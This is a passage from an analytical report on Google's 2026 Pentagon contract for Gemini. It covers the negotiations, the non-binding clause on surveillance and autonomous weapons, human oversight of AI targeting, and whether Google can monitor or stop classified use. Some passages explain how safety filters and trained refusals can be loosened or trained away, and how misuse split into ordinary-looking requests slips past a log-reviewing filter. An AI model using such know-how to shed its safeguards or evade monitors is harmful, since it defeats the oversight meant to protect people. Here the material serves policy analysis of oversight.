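The two sides also discussed expanding Google's secure cloud, which had limited computing capacity for classified work, according to DIGITIMES Asia. One option was to use Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for classified work for the first time. Google could also add racks of graphics processors, the more common kind of AI chip, in the short term. It isn't known which side raised the idea, but it meant Google stood to sell computing equipment as well as access to a model.

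### Who needed the deal more

Google was in a fairly strong negotiating position in February. Gemini was already on GenAI.mil, which serves about three million people. Under the 2025 contract, Google was also advising the Pentagon on its AI strategy and was due to lead seminars on "responsible AI", according to documents Biddle obtained. The Pentagon needed alternatives to Claude, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Officials also hoped that deals with xAI and Google would put pressure on Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*, citing a New York Times report.

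By April, Google's bargaining position was weaker. If Google had refused together with Anthropic in mid-February, and OpenAI had held out too, the Pentagon would have had only xAI. After OpenAI signed on 27 February, the Pentagon had two willing suppliers. A refusal by Google would have left it with less choice and capacity, but it would still have had a replacement for Claude. Turner has argued that Google could perhaps have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown some independence earlier. Google was instead "quietly expanding its Pentagon work" while its rivals argued in public, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026). That was good for business, but it also meant that Google was the last to negotiate its limits and did so without allies.

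The Pentagon still had some reason to want Google. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in late March some federal leaders privately wanted Anthropic's AI back for warfighting and cyber defence, so the new suppliers had evidently not satisfied everybody. But a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that Hegseth's bottom line was "all lawful uses". Google could hope to add wording around that standard but had little prospect of removing it.

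### The pressures on Google

People usually give four reasons why Google could not easily refuse: the treatment of Anthropic, the July deadline, Google's federal business and its antitrust cases. The evidence that these affected Google's decision is much stronger for some than for others.

The pressure from Anthropic's example is the best documented, at least on the Pentagon's side. A source, apparently an official, acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three companies. That is a reported motive for the Pentagon's behaviour, but it does not establish why Google signed. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) says Google can argue that refusing the language would have carried "significant legal and business risks", but does not attribute the argument to anyone at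 the company.

Google faced real risks, although they were less certain by April than in February. The Pentagon had told contractors as well as the military to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Many contractors presumably buy cloud services or office software from Google, so similar treatment could have hurt Google's commercial sales. But no public report says that officials threatened Google with a designation. By mid-April, a judge had also sided with Anthropic in one of its two lawsuits, which made a designation look easier to fight.

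Hegseth set a deadline of 8 July for putting "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Its effect on Google is an inference, which Turner made at the time by telling colleagues that the company could not simply wait the Pentagon out. The deadline probably mattered less to Google than to a new supplier, because Google had accepted the standard for unclassified work in November. Holding out would have put the new classified business at risk first. The deadline also put pressure on the Pentagon's own officials, who needed companies to sign.

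Critics' case is weaker on Google's federal business, which Turner listed among the reasons the company would give in. Google Public Sector was aiming for $6 billion in sales and contracts by 2027, according to DIGITIMES Asia, or about 1.5 percent of the more than $400 billion that Google as a whole took in during 2025. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon had won virtually all of the US government's awards to the largest cloud companies. Google still had a reason to sign, because it could gain more from a growing market than it could lose in existing sales.

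There is no public evidence that anyone raised Google's antitrust cases in the talks or that the cases changed what Google asked for. Turner inferred that Google would avoid angering the administration because the Justice Department had won rulings against the company over search and online advertising. This inference is plausible, since the same president oversees the Justice Department and the Pentagon.

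### What managers told staff

Turner says senior managers told him throughout March that the leadership shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and circulated a memo explaining why he expected Google to give in. He also drafted his own contract terms, which Google did not adopt.

Transformer reports a very similar account from an unnamed DeepMind researcher, who said managers had repeatedly insisted that Google wouldn't cave and had urged staff to trust them. Turner may be that researcher, so both accounts could come from the same person. Google did not respond when Nolan asked for comment on the deal and the staff's reaction to it.

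The managers who gave the assurances may have believed them. They might not have been involved in the talks, or might have thought that a contract with extra language on surveillance and weapons was no longer an "all lawful use" deal. But the assurances were out of date by 16 April at the latest, when The Information reported that Google was discussing that standard.

On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in an internal newsletter that the company strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". He did not mention a deal, according to Transformer, and staff learned of it from the news.

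### The proposal and the signed terms compared

The April column below comes from The Information and, for computing, from DIGITIMES Asia. The signed wording is as Transformer quotes it, except for two items. The term on safety settings comes from Axios, which attributes it to The Information, and the item on access comes from Google's own statement.

| Subject | Under discussion, reported 16 April | Signed, reported 28 April |
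|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful uses" | "Any lawful governmental purpose" |
| Domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Language to "prevent" these uses without proper oversight; exact verb unknown | Gemini is "not intended for, and should not be used for" them without proper oversight |
| Targeting | "Including targeting" | "Including target selection" |
| Human role | "Appropriate" oversight and control | "Appropriate human oversight and control" |
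| Veto | Nothing reported | Google gets no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
| Safety settings | Nothing reported | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Computing | More capacity, possibly with Google's own chips | API access confirmed by Google; capacity unknown |

On surveillance and weapons, Google seems to have got roughly the subjects and qualifications it asked for. "Target selection" may be slightly narrower than "targeting", which can also cover tracking a target or planning the strike, but the April phrase could be a paraphrase. The verb matters more, because "should not" puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon, as Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote on X. Google gave up the most valuable part of its proposal if its draft said "shall not", but much less if the draft already said "should not".

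The Pentagon probably proposed the terms on the veto and the safety settings, since they favour it and fit Hegseth's demand for models free of usage policy constraints. They were not necessarily added late. The person who described the talks in April may not have mentioned them, or may not have seen that part of the draft.

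## What the clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons does

The fullest public version of the clause is in a Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post carried. In it, the two sides agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for ...".

Much of the legal analysis depends on a single verb, so a small slip by The Information's one source could overturn it.

### Reading the sentence

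"Not intended for" describes Gemini's purpose but doesn't stop the Pentagon from trying to use it in other ways. Sellers often use such wording to protect themselves, because a customer who goes outside a product's stated purpose has a weaker complaint when the product fails. If Gemini misidentified a target with nobody checking, Google could answer that both sides had agreed it wasn't meant for that use.

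The word "domestic" excludes surveillance of other countries' populations, so Gemini could help analyse every phone call in a foreign city and the clause would not apply. The reported wording also doesn't specify whether "domestic" refers to where the people are, where the government collects the data or where its analysts sit. It sets no numerical threshold for "mass" surveillance.

The bracketed phrase "including target selection" may be the strongest part of the clause. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that both selects and attacks its targets. The phrase could mean that Gemini should not choose targets without oversight even if a person fires the weapon, which would cover more than the Pentagon's definition does. Or it could refer only to target selection by autonomous weapons, which the definition already covers, and so add nothing. Courts generally assume that people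 put words in a contract for a reason, which supports the broader meaning.

The closing phrase, "without appropriate human oversight and control", could apply only to autonomous weapons or to both autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

If the condition about appropriate oversight applies only to weapons, the parties have agreed that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, even when the surveillance is lawful and closely supervised. If it applies to both, they have agreed only that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance without appropriate oversight. The second reading would rule out very little surveillance, because any government programme has officials in charge of it and analysts reading its results, and the Pentagon could call that oversight.

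American courts have a rule of thumb for either reading. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied the closing phrase of a list in a criminal statute only to the last item. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), it applied the closing phrase of another statute to both of the verbs before it. The grammar of Google's clause favours applying the phrase to both uses, since "without" goes most naturally with "used". On that reading, the Pentagon could use Gemini for surveillance as well as for weapons, with oversight. Engadget evidently read it this way, remarking that some might argue the technology shouldn't be used for such things at all, "oversight or not". A comma or a second sentence would have removed the doubt, so it's a little surprising if Google's lawyers left it in.

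### "Should" and "shall"

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who called "should not" unenforceable, thinks that using Gemini in these ways would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract, according to The Decoder. Transformer also quoted him as saying that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting "can both be lawful under some circumstances". Without a firm ban, the contract's general permission probably covers those lawful uses.

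Federal purchasing law mostly supports him. Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001) describes a dispute over a rule that agencies "should" consider three sources before placing certain orders. The Court of Federal Claims, which hears many contract cases against the government, read the word as "a request or suggestion". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which also decides disputes over contract awards, took a similar view in a case about an Air Force programme. SmallGovCon's *Small Business Set-Asides Not Required Under NETCENTS-2, Says GAO* reports that the Air Force "should" have given priority to small businesses on some orders, but the GAO held that it did not have to.

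A later case helps Google more. *How Claims Court Ruling May Alter High-Dollar Procurements* (Shipley, Beshara and Aldrich, 2022) describes a billion-dollar Army contract for communications in Southwest and Central Asia. A Pentagon regulation said contracting officers "should conduct discussions" with bidders on purchases of $100 million or more. The Army skipped the discussions and rejected a bidder called IAP. The GAO thought the Army was free to skip them, but Judge Matthew Solomson of the Court of Federal Claims disagreed, calling "should" "a term synonymous with neither 'may' nor 'shall'".

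Solomson relied on the definitions in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary federal purchases. There, "shall" is an imperative, while "should" means "an expected course of action or policy" that officials follow "unless inappropriate for a particular circumstance". The Army could therefore depart from the rule only if it had a good reason and recorded it. It lost because it had recorded only a conclusion.

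Applied to Google's clause, this would require the Pentagon to document a reason before using Gemini for, say, unsupervised target selection, which would be a real but modest duty. But the ruling probably does not carry over. Solomson was interpreting a regulation, and Shipley and colleagues note that his decisions do not bind the court's other judges. Google's agreement is probably an other transaction agreement, to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation generally does not apply. Lawfare wrote that the guardrails in such agreements are "whatever the parties negotiate". IAP also knew that it had lost a contract and could make the Army produce its records in court, whereas Google might never learn that the Pentagon had departed from the clause.

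Alex Turner had offered Google a stricter alternative. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his 25-page proposal, which would have banned untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, while still allowing missile defence. The proposal also included audits designed to respect classification. Turner expected the Pentagon to resist any such terms, and it might well have refused these. Still, his draft is evidence that a company could have written limits without banning defensive systems almost everyone accepts.

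### What the clause might still do

Bullock is probably right that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring the clause, but the clause could still have a legal use. Judges and arbitrators read a contract as a whole, and a purpose both sides have agreed on can help them interpret an unclear term elsewhere in it.

Google reportedly has to help adjust Gemini's safety settings at the Pentagon's request. If the Pentagon asked for changes that would make Gemini pick targets with nobody reviewing them, Google could reply that this duty does not cover a use both parties agreed Gemini was not intended for. That argument is reasonable, but it would not clearly succeed. According to Bullock, the contract appears to require Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocks a lawful purpose, and under a separate sentence, Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions.

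The clause could also guide decisions outside court. The Pentagon could include it in its instructions and training for staff who use Gemini. Google could rely on it when deciding which tasks to train and test the model for, and could reasonably decline to assign engineers to improve unsupervised targeting. Neither company statements nor Pentagon announcements show that any of this has happened.

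The clause could also help hold officials publicly accountable. If Gemini turned out to have helped with domestic mass surveillance, members of Congress could ask officials why they had done something their own contract advised against. Officials sometimes avoid actions that could embarrass them in this way. But somebody would have to discover the use first, and it is hard to base public criticism on an unpublished contract. Google could make such criticism easier by publishing the clause, if the Pentagon allowed it.

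Google's public defence of the agreement does not depend on the clause being enforceable. In a statement that eWeek printed, spokesperson Jenn Crider said Google was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supplying AI for national security. She also cited the "private and public sector consensus" on surveillance and weapons. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that providing access to commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security.

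Google defends its terms as normal and its intentions as good. The consensus exists, but it commits the Pentagon to very little, because the Pentagon can share Google's position as long as it decides what oversight is appropriate. Axios quoted Turner calling the clause "aspirational language", which is harsh but fits what Google has said.

### How much a human has to do

"Human oversight" can mean very different amounts of work. In the most demanding form, a person studies the evidence and chooses each target, perhaps using software to organise the information. With less involvement, a person approves or rejects targets from a list the software proposes. With even less, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can interrupt.

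Specialists usually call a system "human in the loop" if it waits for a person's approval before attacking, whether that person chooses the targets or approves a list of them. They call it "human on the loop" if the person can only step in to stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and use force while an operator can override them. The human is "out of the loop" if nobody can observe and correct the system in time.

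The clause does not specify any of these. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that "appropriate human oversight" need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire, according to The Decoder. An operator with a stop button might therefore satisfy the clause. The words "and control" make the requirement slightly stricter, because someone who can only watch has no control, but a stop button does give an operator some control, at least when there is time to press it.

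Diplomats have had similar trouble with "meaningful human control", a phrase long used in negotiations on autonomous weapons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" overly vague and far too contentious, and argues that it draws attention away from the parts of oversight that matter. "Appropriate" has the same weakness, since neither word specifies what an engineer should build or when an operator should refuse.

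On 17 July, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan bill that has not become law. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), the bill would make the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force by autonomous weapons. For intentionally lethal uses, it calls for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because these are alternatives, the least demanding one might be enough. The journal argues that the problem cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

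### The five-second rule

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Some defensive systems would be exempt, including those that shoot down rockets and shells in flight.

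Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases its five-second minimum mainly on studies of people taking back control from self-driving cars. With less than about three seconds, people could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening around them. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less. The group chose five seconds as a minimum within that range. The paper also cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe.

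A driver looking up at the road has an easier job than an operator judging a target, though. The driver mostly has to notice a hazard, whereas the operator may need to know whether a building is still a barracks or whether the satellite image is a month old. The group's military example suggests that five seconds is too short. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds to act. The group concedes that this was too little time to override the machine's recommendation, and that its own rule would only make a remedy possible.

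In an invented case, one operator has an hour to approve or reject 240 targets that an AI system has proposed. That is 15 seconds each, three times what the rule would require. A proper check involves opening the images, looking at their dates and confirming a second source. If this takes two minutes, the operator can properly check only 30 of the 240 targets.

Suppose instead that the operator looks at all 240 targets for five seconds each. This takes 20 minutes and leaves 40 minutes for proper checks, enough for 20 targets. If five percent of the proposals are wrong, the list contains 12 bad targets. An operator who picks the 20 at random will, on average, properly check one of the 12 and give the other 11 only the five-second look.

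Picking the suspicious ones depends on the system reliably flagging its uncertain outputs, but a model in unfamiliar conditions can be wrong with high confidence, as Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses. The operator may also trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias, which research suggests gets worse under time pressure.

| Targets per hour | Time for each | What one operator can do |
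|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | Check every target properly |
| 240 | 15 seconds | Glance at all of them and check 20 |
| 720 | 5 seconds | Glance at all of them and check none |
| 1,200 | 3 seconds | Barely take in what is on the screen |

Oversight in this example starts to weaken above 30 targets an hour. By 720 an hour, each target still gets its five seconds, but oversight is nominal because the operator has time to reject a target only if an error is obvious at a glance. The Pentagon could review the original 240 targets properly by assigning eight operators instead of one, or by taking eight hours. Effective oversight depends mostly on the ratio of people and time to targets, which the reported clause does not mention.

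The rule could be even weaker when a commander approves a list of targets at once. As the group describes it, five seconds must pass between the machine's recommendation and the attack. If a commander approved all 240 targets with one click at noon and the strikes began at three, the strikes would easily meet that requirement. The group designed the rule for attacks at machine speed and calls it a minimum, so this weakness is more a reason not to use the rule as a general test of oversight than a flaw in the proposal.

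More human checking doesn't always improve targeting. The group itself credits Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, with reducing analysts' errors, and a tired person might reject good targets and approve bad ones. But if the Pentagon wants to rely on the machine's accuracy, it should test that accuracy and defend it openly, because approval from someone with no time to disagree doesn't show that the machine is accurate.

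### Ranked targets and foreign data

Suppose Gemini sorts 500 possible targets by military value and shows the top 20 to an officer, who picks five. The words "including target selection" seem to address this kind of use. The Pentagon would say that a human selected the targets because the officer made the final choice. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* would support that claim. It describes the American position as allowing AI to recommend targets as long as it does not replace informed human judgment before the use of force.

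The clause almost certainly permits this, even if "should not" is binding. Gemini has still done much of the selecting, since the officer never saw the other 480. If the model overrated one kind of building, all 20 candidates might share that mistake, and their consistency could reassure the officer. Oversight would be much better if the officer could see why each target ranked where it did and sometimes examined a few from further down the list. The arrangement could still count as "appropriate" without these features if the Pentagon judged it so.

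The surveillance half of the clause works less well for data collected abroad. Suppose the National Security Agency taps a cable abroad and collects ten million messages, 200,000 of which involve people in the United States. Gemini reads them all and flags 1,000 for an analyst. Suppose also that government lawyers approve this under the looser rules for incidentally collected data on Americans.

Most people would probably call a machine reading the messages of 200,000 people in the United States domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon has at least three replies. The collection was foreign, so it was not "domestic". Its purpose was to find foreign threats, so it was not "mass surveillance" of Americans. And an analyst reviewed the 1,000 flagged messages, so there was human oversight, which is a sufficient answer if the clause's closing phrase applies to surveillance as well as weapons. Only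 Gemini would have read the other 9,999,000 messages, and the analyst could not have prevented that because Gemini read them before the review began.

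## Whether Google can see, limit or stop what Gemini does on a classified network

The clause on surveillance and weapons does little for Google if the company never learns that the Pentagon has ignored it. An AI developer can have the power to see how a customer uses its model, to limit what the model will do, and to stop the service. It can have one of these powers without the others, just as a company's auditors can see every payment it makes but can't stop any. People often loosely call all three "control" because a developer normally has them all on the public internet.

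To see, limit or stop what Gemini does on a classified network, Google needs both a contractual right and the technical means. A right to inspect requests doesn't help if the machines can't send those requests to anyone at Google, and an off switch doesn't help if Google has promised not to use it.

### The no-veto term

eWeek, quoting The Information, reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Operational decisions are the ones people make during missions, such as whether to strike a building or whose phone to tap. If officers use Gemini to plan a raid, Google can't insist on approving the raid first.

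Google hasn't confirmed this term, but the Pentagon was clearly looking for suppliers who would accept it. On 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power over" his department. Anthropic's head of policy gave this account, and the government did not dispute it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the order on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk.

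How far the term reaches depends on what "veto" means, and the Pentagon has used the word very broadly. In the memo of 2 March that justified the designation, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by putting restrictive terms in its contract. By that definition, even a fixed list of forbidden uses is a veto. Michael also told the court about a condition that most people would call a veto. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their red lines.

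If Google's contract uses the word as Michael did, the term makes it even harder to read the surveillance and weapons clause as a firm limit. On the narrower meaning, the term only stops Google from intervening in particular missions. That meaning fits the reported words better, because "operational decision-making" describes choices officials make during their work, and a limit both sides agreed on beforehand doesn't interfere with those choices. The Pentagon would probably argue for the broader meaning.

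The term covers only "lawful" decisions, so Google has not given up the right to object to unlawful ones. To use that right, it would have to find out about the decision and then disagree with the government's lawyers. The reported wording also doesn't stop Google from making ordinary business choices, so the company could presumably let the contract expire, decline to build a custom tool or keep its next model off classified networks. These choices would affect what the Pentagon can do in the future without changing how it uses Gemini now.

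None of the reported terms covers whether Google can see what Gemini does on a classified network. No outlet has described a right for Google to receive usage records, visit an installation or question the people who run it, though the contract could contain one.

Google's managers may well conclude that it is safer not to ask how the Pentagon uses Gemini, because Anthropic's experience suggests that merely asking can be risky for a supplier. One of Michael's complaints in the March memo was that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports operations. The district court noted that the record doesn't show what worried the executive, and that Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive had also told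 the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to this use.

### What adjusting the safety settings would involve

Google must also adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to accounts such as Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*. OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, Axios reported. The reported wording doesn't define a safety setting, which could be a filter, a written instruction or a refusal that Google trains into the model. These take very different amounts of work to change.

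Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that check a request before Gemini receives it or an answer before the user sees it. Each scores the text for, say, violent content and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Engineers can raise the threshold in minutes. Google calls thresholds like these "safety settings" in the tools it sells to ordinary software developers, and customers can already loosen many of them. An intelligence analyst who translates terrorist propaganda would constantly set off a normal violence filter, so the Pentagon has a good reason to want it loosened.

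Instructions are text that a system's operator places before every conversation. The operator might tell Gemini that its users are military planners and that it may discuss the effects of weapons. Whoever runs the system can rewrite the instructions, so the Pentagon might not need Google's help to change them on its own network.

Trained refusals are much harder to change. Google teaches a model to decline certain requests by adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. The refusal is spread across those numbers, so engineers can't delete it like a rule. They have to train the model further and deliver a new version. This retraining can also be imprecise, because a model trained to answer one kind of dangerous question may become more willing to answer others. Lin's order describes a similar limit on Claude, which Anthropic can't update like conventional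 software and must instead replace completely with a newly trained model.

The reported duty might therefore be fairly narrow, if it covers only the thresholds that Google's commercial customers can already change. Hegseth's January demand for models free of usage policy constraints suggests a broader reading, in which the duty also covers refusals trained into the model, but no public information shows which reading is correct.

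Many adjustments would be harmless. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the district court's order. Few people would object to Google doing the same for military doctors.

A harder case would be the Pentagon asking Google to stop Gemini from refusing when an officer asks it to rank named people as targets based on their phone records. The reported term does not distinguish this request from the doctors' request. The surveillance and weapons clause would not help Google much, because the Pentagon could answer that an officer will review the list.

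Google's duty to help adjust the filters could give it a little information about classified use. If the Pentagon asks for looser filters on questions about chemical weapons, Google's engineers learn that somebody wants to ask such questions. These requests may be the only information Google regularly gets about how Gemini is used on classified networks. But the Pentagon could easily avoid revealing even this much by asking once for every filter to be loosened as far as possible.

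### What "API access" reveals

Google told Bloomberg in April that the amended contract included API access for the Pentagon. With an API, a customer's software usually sends a request over the internet to Google's data centre, where Google's machines run the model and send back an answer. In that arrangement, Google can record the request, check it with a filter that it can update at any time, and cancel the customer's access.

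An API also works without the internet. Software on a military base can send a request over an internal cable to a server in the next room, which runs Gemini and returns the answer. The Pentagon would still have API access without any data leaving the building. Google's statement could therefore be true whether Google sees every request or none.

The statement does suggest that the Pentagon gets answers from Gemini rather than a copy of the weights that it can alter. That restriction would matter, since anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its refusals. It is weaker on isolated hardware, because the weights have to be stored on machines in the customer's possession. Encryption and contract terms can protect the weights, but Google would find it harder to check whether anyone had tampered with them.

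Google already sells Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud software and hardware that runs outside its own data centres, with an air-gapped option for isolated sites. On 28 May 2025 Google announced that this product and a smaller air-gapped appliance had Level 6 authorisation, and that customers could use Gemini at that level and at the top secret tier, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

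Google had an approved way to run Gemini on isolated secret systems eleven months before it signed the April amendment. The Pentagon probably receives the model this way, though neither side has said so. Google could also run a classified data centre itself, staffed by employees with security clearances and linked only to military networks.

Turner, the former DeepMind researcher, thinks the servers sit on government premises with no connection back to Google. He presents the location as a guess, and nothing he has published suggests that he saw the installation plans, but the guess is sensible because secret systems have to be separate from the commercial cloud. He says managers often reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, which he considers misleading.

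Where the servers are also matters less than who runs them. Google employees with security clearances could run a server on a military base, and military staff could run one in a Google-owned building. The table shows what each arrangement would make technically possible, whatever the contract allows.

| Arrangement | See requests | Limit answers | Stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ordinary cloud, over the internet | Yes | Yes, at any time | Yes, at once |
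| Classified data centre run by Google's cleared staff | Those staff could, if the system gave them access | Yes, through those staff | Yes, through those staff |
| Isolated hardware run by the Pentagon | No | Only before delivery | No, unless the software has an expiry date |

### What Anthropic told the courts about Claude

The best public evidence about a commercial model on classified networks comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, in which the company's control over Claude was a central issue. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might sabotage the model. In March, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said in a sworn declaration that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). A month later, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that it had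 no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

According to Lin's order, Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it hands a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The installed model doesn't change or get worse by itself. Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Before each new version goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't supervise the tests.

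In the government version of Claude, a monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score and stores it, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit", since the company had no technical means to enforce it. Anthropic therefore depended on the Pentagon to comply.

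Anthropic's claim that it had no power over a deployed model is convincing, although the company had an obvious motive to make it, because the designation rested on the fear that it did have such power. The Pentagon controls these systems and had just as strong a motive to prove Anthropic wrong, but it offered the court no evidence that the company could reach a deployed model.

The government then argued instead that a supplier could secretly change a future model before delivering it. In principle, any company that builds models could do this. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. She also wrote that many of the Pentagon's other technology suppliers could try the same thing.

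Anthropic won that case, but the Pentagon had also designated it under a second statute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld that designation. The judges found "ample support" for it, with one dissenting, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The full court may still take up the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. For now, a supplier can still be designated even if it tells a court that it has no off switch.

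Claude's arrangements are a good but imperfect guide to Gemini's, because Anthropic relies on other companies' clouds, whereas Google supplies both the model and a cloud to run it on. Google's cleared staff might maintain the machines and so learn how heavily the Pentagon uses Gemini, which versions it runs and when something breaks. They might not see any prompts, and if they did, they couldn't describe them to colleagues without clearances, who probably include most of the people who build Gemini.

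A supplier with no off switch can still withdraw gradually. If Google ended the relationship, a model on isolated Pentagon hardware could keep working, but it would fall further behind newer models each month, and the Pentagon would have to find someone else to maintain it. Planners would have time to switch rather than losing the model halfway through an attack.

### The objection to a supplier that can interrupt

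In his March memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Government lawyers repeated the point before the appeals court in May, arguing that the company might shut Claude off at any time because of its "ideological" views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Karen Henderson, one of the judges, said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic.

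The objection is sound even if Anthropic never had this power. Suppose Google could suspend Gemini remotely and received an alert, possibly false, that one military office was using it to profile Americans. Google cuts off the whole service while it investigates. A patrol on another continent, which was using Gemini to translate intercepted radio messages, loses its translations during a firefight. Google had no way of knowing that the patrol existed.

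A narrower switch that suspends one office or one kind of task would avoid most of this harm, but Google would need to know a good deal about who uses Gemini and for what. The Pentagon does not want to share that information either. The main difficulty in giving a supplier any power to stop military use is that the supplier will interrupt the wrong people unless it knows enough to be something close to a participant in the operation.

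The objection is much weaker against seeing what Gemini does, because someone who reads a record of last month's requests cannot interrupt anything. Most of the serious proposals for oversight therefore start with records, and they differ mainly over who should read them.

### Logs, and who could read them

A log would store each request and answer, with the user's identity and the time. The log would stay on the classified network at the same level of secrecy as the work, and inspectors would have to go there to read it. The government version of Claude already stores risk scores, which are a more limited record of this kind, so the basic idea is technically possible.

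Human reviewers could manage the amount of reading if a filter selected which requests they saw. In a hypothetical system that handles 200,000 requests a day, a filter that flags one in every thousand would leave 200 to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 33 hours of work a day, or roughly five full-time people, whom the Pentagon could easily afford.

The filter would miss some misuse, though, particularly when each request looks ordinary. An analyst who wanted a profile of a protest organiser could ask Gemini to summarise one phone bill, then list the people at a meeting, then put some dates in order. A reviewer would have to read all of that analyst's requests together to notice the pattern. Logs also create a security risk, because a record of every question military planners ask would be valuable to a foreign spy. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by deleting logs after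 a fixed time, but inspectors would have to review them before then.

Google's own cleared employees are an obvious choice of reviewers because they understand the model and could tell a strange request from a normal one that the software had handled badly. But the government grants their clearances and can revoke them. An employee who found something alarming could report it through official channels, but could not simply tell an uncleared manager. According to The Decoder, the employees who wrote to Google's chief executive in April argued that classified contracts make it impossible for the company's representatives to know how its technology is used. With cleared reviewers, a few people at Google might know, but the managers who decide whether to renew the contract still would not.

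The Pentagon would also dislike the idea. It has already treated one executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust, and cleared reviewers from the same companies would presumably ask many more questions.

Government auditors avoid that problem. The Pentagon has an inspector general, who investigates misconduct inside the department, and Congress has the Government Accountability Office and committee staff with clearances. All of them already deal with secret programmes. But they would check whether the Pentagon had obeyed the law and its own rules, and Google's clause adds almost nothing to either if "should not" isn't binding. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, who works inside the department under review.

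Tillipman argues that the government has failed to secure adequate transparency and audit rights when it buys AI commercially, and she considers this more serious than what suppliers may forbid. Without those rights, auditors could read every request and still not know how the model was trained or what its maker found in testing. Axios reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, wants the Pentagon to modernise how it tests and verifies AI before using it. Better testing would help, but tests done before installation can't detect what people do with the model afterwards.

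A third party that both sides accept could also do the reading. It would be more independent than either side, at least in principle. The Pentagon would still have to grant the third party's staff security clearances and could refuse. Someone would also have to decide what happens if the two sides never agree on a third party.

### Turner's proposal

The most detailed public plan for combining these methods is a 25-page document that Turner wrote in March, while Google was still negotiating. He later published a version that any AI company could use, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. Much of it covers how a company could tell whether a government had broken the bans on untargeted profiling and uncontrolled targeting.

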